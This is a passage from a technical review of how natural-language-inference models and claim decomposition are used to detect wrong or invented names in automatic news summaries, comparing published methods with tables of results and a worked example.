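| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2 | 64.7 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| Two sentences | Sentences | 71.2 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.7 |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 74.4 |
| Sentences | Whole | 58.7 | 61.1 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

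Splitting the texts into sentences raises the MNLI-only model's score from 56.4% to 73.5%. The score of the model also trained on VitaminC rises only from 72.1% to 74.7%, and most of that gain comes from the convolutional layer. In the zero-shot version, this model scores 72.1% whether it processes whole texts or single sentences. Its best zero-shot score, 73.1%, comes from comparing the whole article with one summary sentence at a time.

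So better training data can provide much of the benefit of splitting. VitaminC's premises are also short, averaging 43 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 28 for MNLI, according to Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*. This suggests that a model can learn to judge an article without long premises in training. Training on small differences in wording may matter as much as training on long premises.

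Splitting the article but not the summary, as in the last row of the table, works poorly because a single article sentence can rarely support a summary of several sentences.

### What splitting loses

The library story reports that "Councillor Ruth Adeyemi proposed the closure and voted for it" and continues, "She expects it to save £400,000 a year." Suppose the summary reads "Ruth Adeyemi expects the closure to save £400,000 a year." This is correct, but no single sentence in the article supports it, because the sentence that mentions the saving refers to Adeyemi only as "she".

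If the summary named Helen Forsyth instead, the sentence beginning "She expects" would fit her just as well. An NLI model that receives only that sentence from the article can't determine which name is right. This is probably the most serious problem with splitting the article when checking names, since news reports often name a person once and then use "she", "he" or a job title.

Larger pieces help only if they keep related sentences together. Laban and colleagues' two-sentence pieces do not overlap, so the article would be split into sentences 1 and 2, then 3 and 4. Because the first sentence is about the vote, this split puts "She expects it" in the same piece as the sentence about Tom Brandt and separates it from Adeyemi's name. Overlapping pieces would fix this case but require more calls to the model.

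Summaries also merge facts from different parts of an article. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, estimated from word overlap that 18% to 48% of summary sentences combine two or more article sentences, depending on the dataset. In at least half of these cases, the article sentences did not fit within a window of five consecutive sentences.

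The researchers give the example of a BBC report on a pilots' strike at Lufthansa. A system wrote that the airline had launched a fresh legal challenge to the strike, which could lead to the cancellation of more than 1,000 flights. The article supports the legal challenge but not the number. The full summary sentence scored no higher than 0.61 against any article sentence, with scores rescaled for readability. The researchers then split the summary sentence in two. The article sentence about the legal challenge had scored 0.37 against the full summary sentence, but it scored 7.81 against the half about the challenge. The half with the number scored no higher than 1.74 against any article sentence.

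### Choosing the evidence

A compromise is to score sentences one at a time to find the relevant evidence, then evaluate that evidence together. Schuster and colleagues do this with SENTLI, an NLI model trained on five datasets. They score every article sentence against the hypothesis and select those with the highest entailment scores and those with the highest contradiction scores. They then combine the selected sentences into one premise and run the model twice, once with the supporting sentences first and once with the contradicting ones first, and average the results. Because the sentences share a premise, the model can compare one that seems to support a name with another that seems to rule it out.

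The benefit was small on Laban and colleagues' six test sets, where putting SENTLI into SummaC-ZS raised the average from 72.1% to 73.3%. Rereading the selected sentences and using the lowest score in each summary, instead of the summary's average score, brought the result to about 73.5%. Rereading alone helped on the XSum set (59.3% to 62.7%) but hurt on Kryściński and colleagues' set (89.5% to 86.1%). This difference fits the more condensed style of XSum summaries. The benefit was much larger on contracts, which averaged 80 sentences.

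SENTLI selects a fixed number of sentences. Zhang and colleagues' method, InFusE, lets the number vary. It ranks the article sentences by how well they entail the summary sentence and how well the summary sentence entails them, then adds them to the premise one at a time. It stops when the probability of "neutral" stops falling. The researchers compared four methods with the same NLI model, measuring the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a faithful summary scores higher than an unfaithful one. A score of 50 is again chance:

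| Premise | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article, in chunks if too long | 72.8 | 64.4 |
| Best single sentence (SummaC-ZS) | 70.3 | 74.5 |
| Fixed number of sentences (SENTLI) | 73.6 | 75.8 |
| Varying number of sentences (InFusE) | 73.4 | 76.2 |

Reading the whole article worked better than relying on the best single sentence on XSum, but was about ten points worse on CNN/DailyMail. Selecting several sentences did well on both, which makes it the safer choice when a newsroom's summaries vary in style. It still won't always select the sentence that explains a pronoun, and all the methods tested on summaries with wrong pronouns or references gave them fairly high scores, although there were few such cases.

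None of this worked for summaries that combine several news articles. On MultiNews, where each summary covers two to six articles, the best AUC was 53.2. Zhang and colleagues blame repetition between the articles, which can fill the selected evidence with near-duplicates.

### Reading the whole article

Many NLI models can process only 512 tokens at a time, and software often cuts off the rest. The articles in Laban and colleagues' test sets average 679 tokens. A person who first appears near the end of a story may therefore be missing from the model's input, and a correct name in the summary would look invented.

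Below that limit, whole articles are less of a problem than the early results suggest if the hypothesis is short. Schuster and colleagues tested SENTLI on DocNLI, a set of long documents mostly from news. With hypotheses of at most 20 tokens, the model did well on premises much longer than those in its training data, and got sharply worse only near the input limit. For premises over 512 tokens, its F1 score was 0.21 on truncated documents and 0.41 when it scored each sentence separately. They recommend using the whole text when it fits and the claim is short, and splitting it when it doesn't fit or when someone needs to see the evidence.

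Another approach is to train on documents from the start, as Mishra and colleagues did with reading tests. *Falsesum* (2022) generates document-level NLI examples for summaries by automatically altering text to create errors. Later checkers accept much longer inputs. *VeriTrail* (2025) describes AlignScore, which splits a source into chunks of about 350 tokens, and a version of MiniCheck that uses chunks of about 32,000. A 32,000-token chunk holds almost any news article, so the article rarely needs splitting. The summary still needs to be split if the checker is to show where the error is.

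### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has kept the table of sentence pairs and tried to make its scores more reliable. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping*, noticed that some article sentences get high scores against almost anything. In one article, a sentence about psychology and rage appeared to contradict many of the sentences around it, which is unlikely in a coherent report. Their method, HaluMap, measures this background by comparing the article with itself, and subtracts it:

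corrected score(m, n) = score(m, n) − average score of article sentence m against the article's own sentences

Here m is an article sentence and n is a summary sentence. If an article sentence has an average entailment score of 0.30 against the rest of the article, a score of 0.35 against a summary sentence is weak evidence, and the correction reduces it to 0.05.

HaluMap averaged 75.8% on five of the six SummaC test sets, compared with 70.7% for SummaC-ZS. Without the correction, HaluMap uses the same highest-then-average formula as SummaC-ZS and scores 74.4%, so the first 3.7 points of the gain probably come from a stronger NLI model. The correction adds the other 1.4. On LLM-AggreFact, a newer collection that includes summaries and answers to search queries, HaluMap scored 69.6% and SummaC-ZS 67.9%. MiniCheck, which was trained specifically for this task, scored 74.7%.

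Splitting the summary can still help a small detector. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, tested the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a 439 MB classifier that scores how consistent one text is with another. Given whole summaries, HHEM caught only 32.2% of those with hallucinations, because most sentences in a bad summary are correct and keep the overall score high. The researchers then split each summary into segments, retrieved matching passages from the source for each one, and flagged the summary if any segment scored low:

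| | Whole summary | Segments with retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated summaries caught | 32.2% | 54.4% |
| Sound summaries passed | 79.4% | 69.0% |
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.7% |

Flagging a summary for any one bad segment is bound to produce more flags, and false alarms rose from 20.6% to 31.0%. Accuracy improved anyway, so some of the extra flags were correct, but the detector still missed almost half of the bad summaries. The experiment changed the summary and the evidence together, so it is impossible to tell which change mattered more. The method was also slow, with eight hours of preparation for ten minutes of scoring by HHEM.

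Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, avoid choosing a single size for the article's pieces. Their system, HallDetect, divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, which gives at most 31 overlapping views of the same text. A language model breaks the summary into short claims, and an NLI model checks each claim c against every chunk k:

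score(c) = max_k P(entailment) − max_k P(contradiction)

The two maxima can come from different chunks. A pronoun and the name it refers to may be apart in the smallest chunks but together in a larger one, so this design could avoid the problem with "She expects it". If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole summary. Otherwise it flags the summary if the geometric mean of the claim scores is below 0.5.

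HallDetect can still miss an invented name, because the name often makes a claim neutral, with entailment and contradiction probabilities both near zero. If contradiction is slightly higher, HallDetect flags the summary at once. If entailment is slightly higher, the result depends on the length of the summary. For example, if the claim with the invented name scores 0.02 and every other claim scores 0.95, a summary of three claims gets 0.74 overall (lower is better) and fails, but a summary of ten claims gets 0.35 and passes.

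HallDetect outperformed methods with similar computing needs on three of four test sets, one of which contains CNN/DailyMail summaries. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not compare it directly with SummaC or MiniCheck, so it is unclear how much using multiple chunk sizes helps.

It makes sense to break summary sentences into claims because a sentence usually contains several. *Averaging Bias* (2026) used a language model to split more than 10,000 summary sentences from two datasets and found an average of about five claims per sentence. A low entailment score for such a sentence can show that something in it lacks support, but not whether the problem is a name, a date or a verb.

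## How can the judgement be tied to one particular name?

When a summary sentence gets a low entailment score, an editor still needs to know which name, if any, to correct. Several methods can tie the judgement to one name, but they all depend on wrong names lowering the score.

### Do wrong names lower the score?

In an appendix to their paper, Sridhar and Visser took 2,000 random article-summary pairs from the XSum training data and used BART-large, trained on MNLI, to score whether each article entailed its summary. Summaries with an entity hallucination had a mean entailment score of 0.243, and those without had a mean of 0.433.

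The association is in the expected direction. Sridhar and Visser took it as proof that NLI can detect entity hallucinations, but two averages are not enough to show that. Low scores were common in both groups, and the groups only separated clearly at high scores. A high score is therefore some reassurance about the names, but a low score is weak evidence that one of them is wrong. The appendix gives no threshold or error rate, so readers cannot calculate how many wrong names a checker would catch or how many correct ones it would flag.

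Other errors probably explain some of the low scores in the group without entity hallucinations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, re-examined the 500 XSum reference summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. Most had an extrinsic error, but only 35.9% had one in a named entity and 18.2% had one in a number or quantity. Many summaries without hallucinated names therefore contain something else the article doesn't support.

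The appendix also doesn't explain how Sridhar and Visser decided which summaries contained a hallucination. If they used a name lookup, the experiment compares one automatic check with another, and summaries with swapped names would have ended up in the "clean" group. Since journalists wrote all 2,000 summaries, many of the unsupported names are probably true details from the opening sentence that XSum removes, and errors made by a summarisation program may get different scores.

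### Retrieving the sentences about each name

One way to bring names into the check is to use them to choose the evidence. The inputs are the article and one summary sentence:

1. Use NER to find the names in the summary sentence.
2. For each name, find the article sentences that mention it or an alias, such as a surname, a job title or a pronoun.
3. If a name has no such sentence, flag it.
4. Join the sentences found for all the names into one premise, and run the NLI model with the summary sentence as the hypothesis.
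5. If the entailment score is below a chosen threshold, flag every name in the sentence.

Step 4 joins the evidence because no single article sentence covers both Adeyemi's proposal and Brandt's vote.

Aliases are the hard part of step 2. *FENICE* (Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli, 2024) gives an example from a rugby report. The summary named Billy Vunipola, but the best matching article sentence referred to him as "the 24-years-old player", and the NLI model scored the pair at only 0.6. FENICE runs coreference software on the article to find the player's other descriptions, substitutes each one into a copy of the matching sentence, and keeps the highest score. This would also connect "She expects it to save £400,000 a year" with Ruth Adeyemi. But if the software links "she" to the wrong councillor, the rewritten sentence will support the wrong name.

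The bigger weakness is that step 4 produces one score for the whole sentence, so unless a name is missing from the article, the procedure can only pass all the names or flag all of them.

*Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model as the NLI model. The model first judges the whole sentence against the source. If the sentence passes, an NER service tags its names, and the language model judges each tagged name in turn, with instructions to ignore everything else. One failed name is enough to flag the sentence. The researchers added this second round because language models sometimes overlooked details when judging a full sentence.

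With GPT-4, the extra round helped a little. These are macro F1 scores, the average of the F1 for hallucinated texts and the F1 for sound ones:

| | Sentence check only | Name check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,130 summaries, half with artificial errors | 0.666 | 0.667 | 0.677 |
| Kryściński and colleagues' 503 sentences | 0.858 | 0.834 | 0.876 |

The second round can only add flags, so it is bound to cause some false alarms. On the artificial errors, it raised the F1 for hallucinated summaries from 0.578 to 0.628 but lowered the F1 for sound ones from 0.753 to 0.725. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models may overlook fewer details in the first round.

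An ordinary NLI classifier can't follow an instruction to ignore part of a sentence, so the software has to change the hypothesis to get a separate score for each name.

### Splitting the sentence into claims

The most common way to do this is claim decomposition:

1. Break the summary sentence into short claims, with one name in each where possible.
2. Score each claim against the article, or against pieces of it, and keep the best score.
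3. Flag the name in any claim that scores below the threshold.

Some claims need two names. "Adeyemi criticised Brandt" can't be split any further, so a low score could be due to either name.

Scirè and colleagues use GPT-3.5, or a small model trained to imitate it, to write the claims. They score each claim against each article sentence by subtracting the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, and keep the highest score. If a claim still scores below 0.8 after the coreference step, they also compare it with five-sentence passages and with the whole article. They average the claim scores to rate the summary, but an editor looking for a wrong name should look at the claims one by one.

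Splitting a summary into claims adds a source of error, because a name that the extractor leaves out never gets checked. Scirè and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's claims with human-written ones by word overlap, and got 80.1 for precision and 70.9 for recall. Some of the shortfall may come from harmless differences in wording, but the lower recall suggests that the extractor also omits content.

When a language model extracts claims from a summary, it may correct an implausible statement while rewriting it, and the checker would then approve a claim that wasn't in the summary. To prevent this, HallDetect, the system from Oukelmoun and colleagues that compares claims with chunks of several sizes, prompts the model to copy each claim exactly, even if it looks wrong. The model lists at most ten claims per summary, so names in a long summary could go unchecked.

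The researchers illustrate the output with an invented article about a transit plan. The mayor supports the plan and council member David Hsu votes against it, but the summary reads "Mayor Ortiz opposed the expansion." In this example, the claim's highest entailment probability is 0.18 and its highest contradiction probability is 0.86, for a score of −0.68. The contradicting evidence is the sentence in which the mayor talks about shorter commutes. An editor can see at once where the summary is wrong, but still has to work out whether to change the name to Hsu or the verb to "supported".

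On a set of CNN/DailyMail summaries with human labels, HallDetect found nearly all the unfaithful ones. Precision here is the share of flagged summaries that were unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful summaries that the method flagged:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model on whole texts | 0.833 | 0.517 | 0.638 |
| HallDetect, claims from Llama 3.1 | 0.580 | 1.000 | 0.734 |
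| HallDetect, claims from Mistral | 0.627 | 0.970 | 0.762 |
| HallDetect, claims from Gemma 2 | 0.643 | 0.961 | 0.771 |

The improvement in F1 doesn't clearly show that HallDetect is better at telling good summaries from bad. Lei and colleagues counted 122 unfaithful and 113 faithful summaries in this set, so a checker that flagged every summary would have an F1 of 0.68. If HallDetect's labels were the same, its best version flagged about 58% of the faithful summaries, compared with 11% for the whole-text model. Balanced accuracy would then be about 69% for HallDetect and 70% for the whole-text model. Splitting the summary into claims and the article into chunks seems to have reduced missed errors but increased false alarms.

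Oukelmoun and colleagues chose this balance because they consider a missed hallucination worse than a false alarm in an audit. They identify coreference as the main limitation, because a pronoun separated from its name can produce a false contradiction.

A newer system, Enoki, narrows the error down to a few words. Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026), in *Enoki*, extract facts in the form subject, relation, object, and add detail one step at a time. In their example, the source describes enoki as a mushroom cultivated in China and the answer has "northern China". The extracted facts are:

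- Enoki is a mushroom (entailed).
- Enoki is cultivated in China (entailed).
- Enoki is cultivated in northern China (not entailed).

Since the only new word in the unsupported fact is "northern", Enoki marks that word.

The main entity-level test of this used *HalluEntity* (2025), a dataset of ChatGPT-written biographies with 18,785 labelled entities. Rykov and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precise a checker's flags remain as it flags more items (100 is perfect). Enoki scored 55.1 with a language model extracting the facts and 46.8 with grammar rules alone. The best earlier fact extractor scored 39.8 in the same pipeline, and GPT-5.2, prompted to find the errors itself, scored 36.6. Removing the step-by-step detail barely changed Enoki's best score here, from 55.1 to 54.8. Biographies are full of names and dates, but they are not news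 summaries, and the labelled units include verbs and phrases as well as names.

Enoki may also fail to mark a wrong person's name when that name is the subject of a fact. When a fact fails, the published rule marks the object or the newly added part of it. If the name is wrong in "Tom Brandt proposed the closure", Enoki would presumably mark "the closure" and leave "Tom Brandt" unmarked.

Summaries also contain pronouns, and a claim such as "She voted against it" is hard to check without a name. Rykov and colleagues tried replacing pronouns with names before extracting facts, but left the step optional. Its effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.1, depending on the dataset, because the software sometimes inserted the wrong name.

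### Does splitting improve accuracy?

The evidence for splitting claims into smaller facts is mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports an experiment in which each claim was split into two to four facts and passed only if all of them did. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, while some smaller checkers improved and others got worse. Because splitting also took two to four times as much computation, the paper recommends against it until there is a clear benefit.

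Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the passages in news articles that settled each one. Splitting helped a language model judge the full rumour when each smaller claim came with its own passage and a reliable verdict. When every claim came with the same block of evidence, splitting made no difference or made the judgements worse. The smaller facts in the MiniCheck experiment all shared one document, so the same problem may have arisen there. Judging rumours is a different task from checking a summary, but the result supports selecting evidence separately for each claim.

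Akhter and colleagues also found that the model did less damage when it abstained on a small claim than when it was confidently wrong. This suggests that a newsroom could send claims with middling scores to a person instead of forcing the model to answer yes or no.

Splitting a summary can still save an editor time by pointing to the right clause, even if it doesn't make judgements of whole summaries more accurate. Scoring everything in one pass can also fail badly. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) found none of its single-pass methods usable on summaries. The errors its NLI model missed were often single altered facts whose evidence came after the point where the software cut off the article.

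### Trying other names in the same place

Name substitution uses a comparison to find the wrong name:

1. For each name in the summary, list the names of the same type in the article, such as other people or other dates.
2. Make a copy of the summary with each of these in place of the original name.
3. Score the original and all the copies against the article.
4. If a copy scores clearly higher than the original, flag the name and suggest the replacement.

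The rest of the sentence stays the same, so an unusual paraphrase should lower all the scores by a similar amount. The comparison therefore depends less on a fixed threshold than the other methods do.

Chen and colleagues used this approach to correct summaries. They tested only names, dates and quantities that did not appear in a similar form in the article, so their system was not designed to find two swapped names. In one example, a model-generated summary gave 2007 as the year Ban Ki-moon was elected to a second term as UN secretary-general. The article did not contain that year, and the system replaced it with "21 June 2011", the date of his re-election.

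The researchers found that NLI models trained on MNLI did not choose well between such similar sentences, so they trained their own model. They took XSum reference summaries whose names all occurred in the article and made incorrect copies by replacing a name with another of the same type. One part of the training objective penalises the model when the incorrect copy scores too close to the correct one, or above it:

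ranking loss = max(0, ŷ₋ − ŷ₊ + γ)

Here ŷ₊ is the score of the correct summary, ŷ₋ is the score of the incorrect copy, and γ is the required gap between them. If γ is 0.2, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 incur no penalty, while scores of 0.6 and 0.5 incur a penalty of 0.1.

The system changed 13.3% of the summaries that BART wrote for the XSum test set. Two experts judged a random sample of 95 of these, before and after the change:

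| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Extrinsic error | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Intrinsic error | 1.7% | 29.1% |

More than twice as many summaries were faithful afterwards, but the system had often replaced an invented name with a wrong one from the article. This is arguably a worse error, because looking up names in the article would catch the invented name but not its replacement.

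Many of these mistakes occur when the article does not contain a correct replacement. One summary gave Helmut Kohl's age at death as 87, which the article did not mention, and the system changed it to 39. Another summary mentioned three fugitives. A reader could infer that number from the article, which did not contain the word "three", but the system changed it to two. It therefore seems safer to show an editor the suggested name than to insert it automatically.

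Chen and colleagues also measured how well the system identified hallucinated summaries from four older models. Precision was between 80% and 88%, and recall was between 38% and 62%. The precision figures are less impressive than they look, because extrinsic errors were so common in these models' summaries that flagging every summary would have given a precision of at least 63%. Recall was low partly because many errors did not involve a name or number.

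### The same summary under three methods

The library story, in which Ruth Adeyemi proposed the closure and Tom Brandt voted against it, shows how the methods can disagree.

Take two faulty summaries, each with two names:

- **Invented name:** Ruth Adeyemi proposed closing the library, and Helen Forsyth voted against it.
- **Swapped names:** Tom Brandt proposed closing the library, and Ruth Adeyemi voted against it.

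The scores below are made up for illustration. Retrieval and claim splitting flag a name if the entailment score is below 0.50. Substitution flags it if replacing the name raises the score by at least 0.30.

| Summary | Name | Retrieval | Claim splitting | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name | Ruth Adeyemi | 0.03, flag | 0.97, pass | 0.04 to 0.01 with Brandt, pass |
| Invented name | Helen Forsyth | No sentence found, flag | 0.05, flag | 0.04 to 0.95 with Brandt, flag |
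| Swapped names | Tom Brandt | 0.02, flag | 0.03, flag | 0.01 to 0.03 with Adeyemi, pass |
| Swapped names | Ruth Adeyemi | 0.02, flag | 0.01, flag | 0.01 to 0.04 with Brandt, pass |

In the example with the invented name, Forsyth, retrieval finds the sentences about Adeyemi's proposal and the saving she expects, but none for Forsyth. It correctly flags Forsyth, but it also wrongly flags Adeyemi because the sentences about her do not entail the half of the summary about Forsyth. Claim splitting does not flag Adeyemi because it scores "Ruth Adeyemi proposed closing the library" separately. Substitution does not flag her either, because replacing her name with Brandt makes the sentence worse. It is also the only method that finds the correct name to replace Forsyth.

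For the swapped names, retrieval and claim splitting flag both people, but substitution misses the error. Substitution changes one name at a time, which produces "Ruth Adeyemi proposed closing the library, and Ruth Adeyemi voted against it" or the same sentence with Brandt twice. Each version corrects one half of the sentence and leaves the other half wrong, so the score stays low. The software could also try exchanging the two names, which might raise the score to 0.96.

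Combining the methods works better, by splitting the sentence into claims and then substituting names within each one. Replacing Brandt with Adeyemi in "Tom Brandt proposed closing the library" makes that claim correct, even if other parts of the sentence are wrong. This takes more calls to the model, but only the claims that fail need the second step.

### Judging each grammatical relation

Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, divide the sentence even more finely. A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on and labels the link, which linguists call an arc. In "Tom Brandt proposed closing the library", one arc marks "Brandt" as the subject of "proposed" and another marks "library" as the object of "closing". Their method, dependency arc entailment, works as follows:

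1. Parse the summary sentence and discard arcs that carry little meaning, such as punctuation.
2. Feed the source text and the summary sentence to a language model together, which gives each word a vector that reflects its context.
3. For each arc, join the vectors for its two words and its label, and use a small classifier to estimate the probability that the source entails the relation.
4. Average the probabilities to score the sentence, and look at the lowest ones to find the error.

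In symbols, the score of a summary sentence h given a source x is

F(h, x) = (1/|d(h)|) × Σ F(a, x)

where d(h) is the set of arcs in h, |d(h)| is their number, and F(a, x) is the probability for arc a. By the researchers' own definition, one unsupported arc makes a sentence unfaithful, so the lowest probability would be the natural score. They used the average because the lowest value was very unstable.

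Labelling arcs by hand would be slow and difficult, so Goyal and Durrett made their training data from paraphrases. They treated every arc in a good paraphrase as entailed. They then had a model write ten paraphrases of each sentence, and treated arcs that appeared only in the lowest-ranked ones as not entailed. When they labelled 100 sentence pairs by hand, they agreed with 82% of the automatic labels.

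On the 373 pairs of correct and incorrect summary sentences from Falke and colleagues, the method scored the correct sentence higher 83.6% of the time, about as often as people chose it. The best sentence-level NLI model, which used the same language model (ELECTRA), reached 82.0%, only about six pairs fewer. The NLI model's accuracy also varied widely during training, and its peak was higher than the best arc model's.

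The evidence for arcs is stronger in a comparison where both kinds of model learned from the same sentences. With paraphrase data, the arc model scored 83.6% and the sentence model 73.9%. With data derived from MNLI, they scored 78.5% and 68.8%.

These tests measure how well the method ranks sentences. Goyal and Durrett's evidence that it can also locate errors consists mainly of examples. In those examples, the method assigns the lowest probabilities to the wrong subject or object, even when the rest of the sentence is correct, while an NLI model gives the sentence a high score. Swapping two councillors produces this kind of error.

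A low score for the link between "Brandt" and "proposed" does not show which of the two words is wrong. Arcs also do not mark negation, so the model has to distinguish "voted" from "did not vote" using context. The method was less reliable with synonyms. Each of the 373 pairs uses a single source sentence, so applying the method to a whole article would require finding the relevant sentences first.

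### A production system that combines several checks

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, describe a system that Microsoft built for its own products. It has three detectors:

- An NER service finds names in the output that the source does not support and gives a confidence score for each.
- An NLI model scores how well the source document supports the text.
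- A span detector judges each token and highlights the ones that look hallucinated.

Gradient-boosted decision trees combine the results. These are small trees built in sequence, each correcting some of the errors of those before it. For instance, a tree might treat an unmatched name as serious only if the NLI score is also poor. The output is a single number for how likely the text is to contain a hallucination, and the NER and span detectors indicate where it might be.

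The researchers examined 500 outputs from production and benchmark systems and found hallucinations in 34. New entities accounted for only 5% of the intrinsic errors, so the researchers wanted more than a name check. The sample is small, and the 5% figure is low partly by definition, since a name that is absent from the source would normally count as an extrinsic error.

They tested each detector on an internal set of 1,400 summaries and on 1,700 examples from the SummaC test sets. All figures are percentages:

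| | Internal: precision | Internal: recall | SummaC: precision | SummaC: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NER | 49.6 | 39.7 | 90.2 | 57.2 |
| NLI | 53.9 | 59.1 | 86.4 | 71.7 |
| Span detector | 61.0 | 66.8 | 88.1 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60.4 | 66.2 | 89.6 | 74.3 |

The NER check found the fewest errors on both sets. The span detector, trained on data labelled by GPT-4, did about as well as GPT-4 and took 1.3 seconds per request instead of 7.9. Scores were much lower on the internal set, perhaps partly because of its labels. When the researchers examined 20 cases where GPT-4 and the human annotators disagreed, they judged the annotators wrong in 11 and GPT-4 wrong in 9.

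The comparison does not include the combined score, so it is unclear how much the decision trees add to the span detector. When the system flagged about 3% of outputs in live use, more than 80% of its flags matched GPT-4's labels. But GPT-4 had also labelled the roughly 10,000 examples used to train the trees, so this agreement mostly measures how well the system imitates GPT-4.

A human check gave a lower figure. Wang and colleagues ran the system on 630 bullet points from summaries, and it flagged 25. An independent reviewer confirmed 15 of them, a precision of 60%. Wang and colleagues do not report how many errors the 605 points that passed contained.

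## Does an entailment model notice when one name replaces another?

Every method that checks names with an NLI model relies on the entailment score falling when a name is wrong. "Peter signed a deal" does not follow from "John signed a deal", but early NLI models often got such pairs wrong. Later models did better after training on pairs that differ only in a name, a number or some other detail.

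### Changed names and switched roles

Mitra, Shrivastava and Baral (2019), in *Understanding Roles and Entities*, built two datasets to test this. For one of them, NER-CHANGED, they took sentences from bAbI, a collection of simple artificial stories, and replaced the person in each with a placeholder, which they filled from a list of 15 gender-neutral names. One pair has the premise "Kendall moved to the hallway", the hypothesis "Peyton moved to the hallway" and the label neutral. They also took longer sentences from a corpus of text annotated for meaning and changed the names of people, cities and countries, as well as dates and numbers. One of these pairs, in which a daily payment of 35 dirams becomes 62 dirams, is labelled a contradiction.

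ROLE-SWITCHED keeps both names but swaps their roles. It pairs the premise "Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle" with the hypothesis "Peyton lent Kendall a bicycle", again labelled neutral. A summary would make the same mistake by naming Tom Brandt as the councillor who proposed closing the library. The researchers found suitable verbs using VerbNet, a lexicon that lists the roles each verb allows.

Both datasets also contain pairs of identical sentences labelled entailment, so that a model can't do well by rejecting everything. These are the shares of pairs that each model labelled correctly:

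| Training data | Test | ESIM | ESIM with string comparison | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Changed names | 33.59% | 33.08% | 8.37% |
| SNLI + changed names | Changed names | 51.96% | 92.61% | 80.55% |
| SNLI | Switched roles | 53.96% | 53.96% | 20.81% |
| SNLI + switched roles | Switched roles | 87.33% | 90.29% | 72.15% |

All the models did badly after training on SNLI alone. Training on matching examples as well helped BERT a great deal on both tests, but ESIM still got only about half of the changed-name pairs right.

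The test behind the 8.37% counted BERT as wrong when it labelled a neutral pair a contradiction, although the difference between those labels matters little in summary checking. SNLI may encourage this mistake, since its paired sentences describe the same scene. Mitra and colleagues do not report which wrong labels BERT chose, so the 8.37% does not show that it accepted 92% of the wrong names.

With SNLI training alone, both versions of ESIM scored exactly 53.96% on switched roles, and decomposable attention scored 54.62%. These scores would make sense if about 54% of the test pairs were identical and the models almost always answered "entailment". But BERT, which scored 20.81%, must then have rejected many exact copies, which would be strange for a model that does well on SNLI. The paper does not give the share of identical pairs, so this is a guess, but I would not put much weight on the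 two lowest figures. ESIM's scores on single examples are clearer evidence of the problem. It gave "entailment" a probability of 82% when John went to the kitchen in the premise and Peter did in the hypothesis, and 96% for the switched bicycle loan.

### Why one name can look like another

ESIM and decomposable attention represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word. "John" and "Peter" occur in similar sentences, so their vectors are similar. The models then compare each premise word i with each hypothesis word j by multiplying their vectors:

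eᵢⱼ = aᵢ · bⱼ

When two sentences differ only in a name, each word still matches its counterpart most strongly, including the two names. The match scores therefore look almost the same as those for an exact copy, which is always entailed.

To fix this, Mitra and colleagues added a comparison of the spelling:

e′ᵢⱼ = λᵢⱼeᵢⱼ + (1 − λᵢⱼ)symᵢⱼ

Here symᵢⱼ is zero if the two words are spelled differently and a fixed positive weight if they are spelled the same. The model learns λᵢⱼ, a number between 0 and 1, from the types of the two words (name, number, date or other). It can therefore rely on meaning for ordinary words, where "shut" should match "closed", and on spelling for names.

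With matching training data, the fix raised ESIM's score on changed names from 52% to 93% and left its accuracy on SNLI almost unchanged. Without that data it made no difference, presumably because the model had no examples from which to learn when spelling matters. The fix might cause trouble with nicknames and acronyms. The researchers did not try it on BERT, whose word vectors depend on the rest of the sentence.

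The test does not closely resemble news checking. Many of its sentences are short and built from templates, and the same procedure produced the training and test pairs, so the improved scores mainly show that the models can learn this kind of pair. The low starting scores come from models trained on photo captions, and Mitra and colleagues suspected that those captions contain few examples of this kind.

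MNLI covers a wider range of text, but *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that models trained on it tend to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. Some of its labels also reward a model for overlooking details. *MERGE* (2025) quotes a pair in which a 1994 poll in the premise becomes a 1984 poll in the hypothesis. Three of five annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction, so the official label is entailment. One pair is weak evidence about the whole dataset, but a news editor would want a checker to flag the changed year as an error.

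### FactCC: swapping names within an article

Kryściński and colleagues made training data for their checker, FactCC, by damaging sentences from CNN/DailyMail articles:

1. Pick a random sentence from an article. It is consistent with the article by definition.
2. Make a paraphrase by translating it into another language and back, and label this consistent too.
3. Make inconsistent versions by replacing a name, number or pronoun, or by adding or removing "not".
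4. Duplicate or delete a few words at random, because summarisation programs make such slips too.

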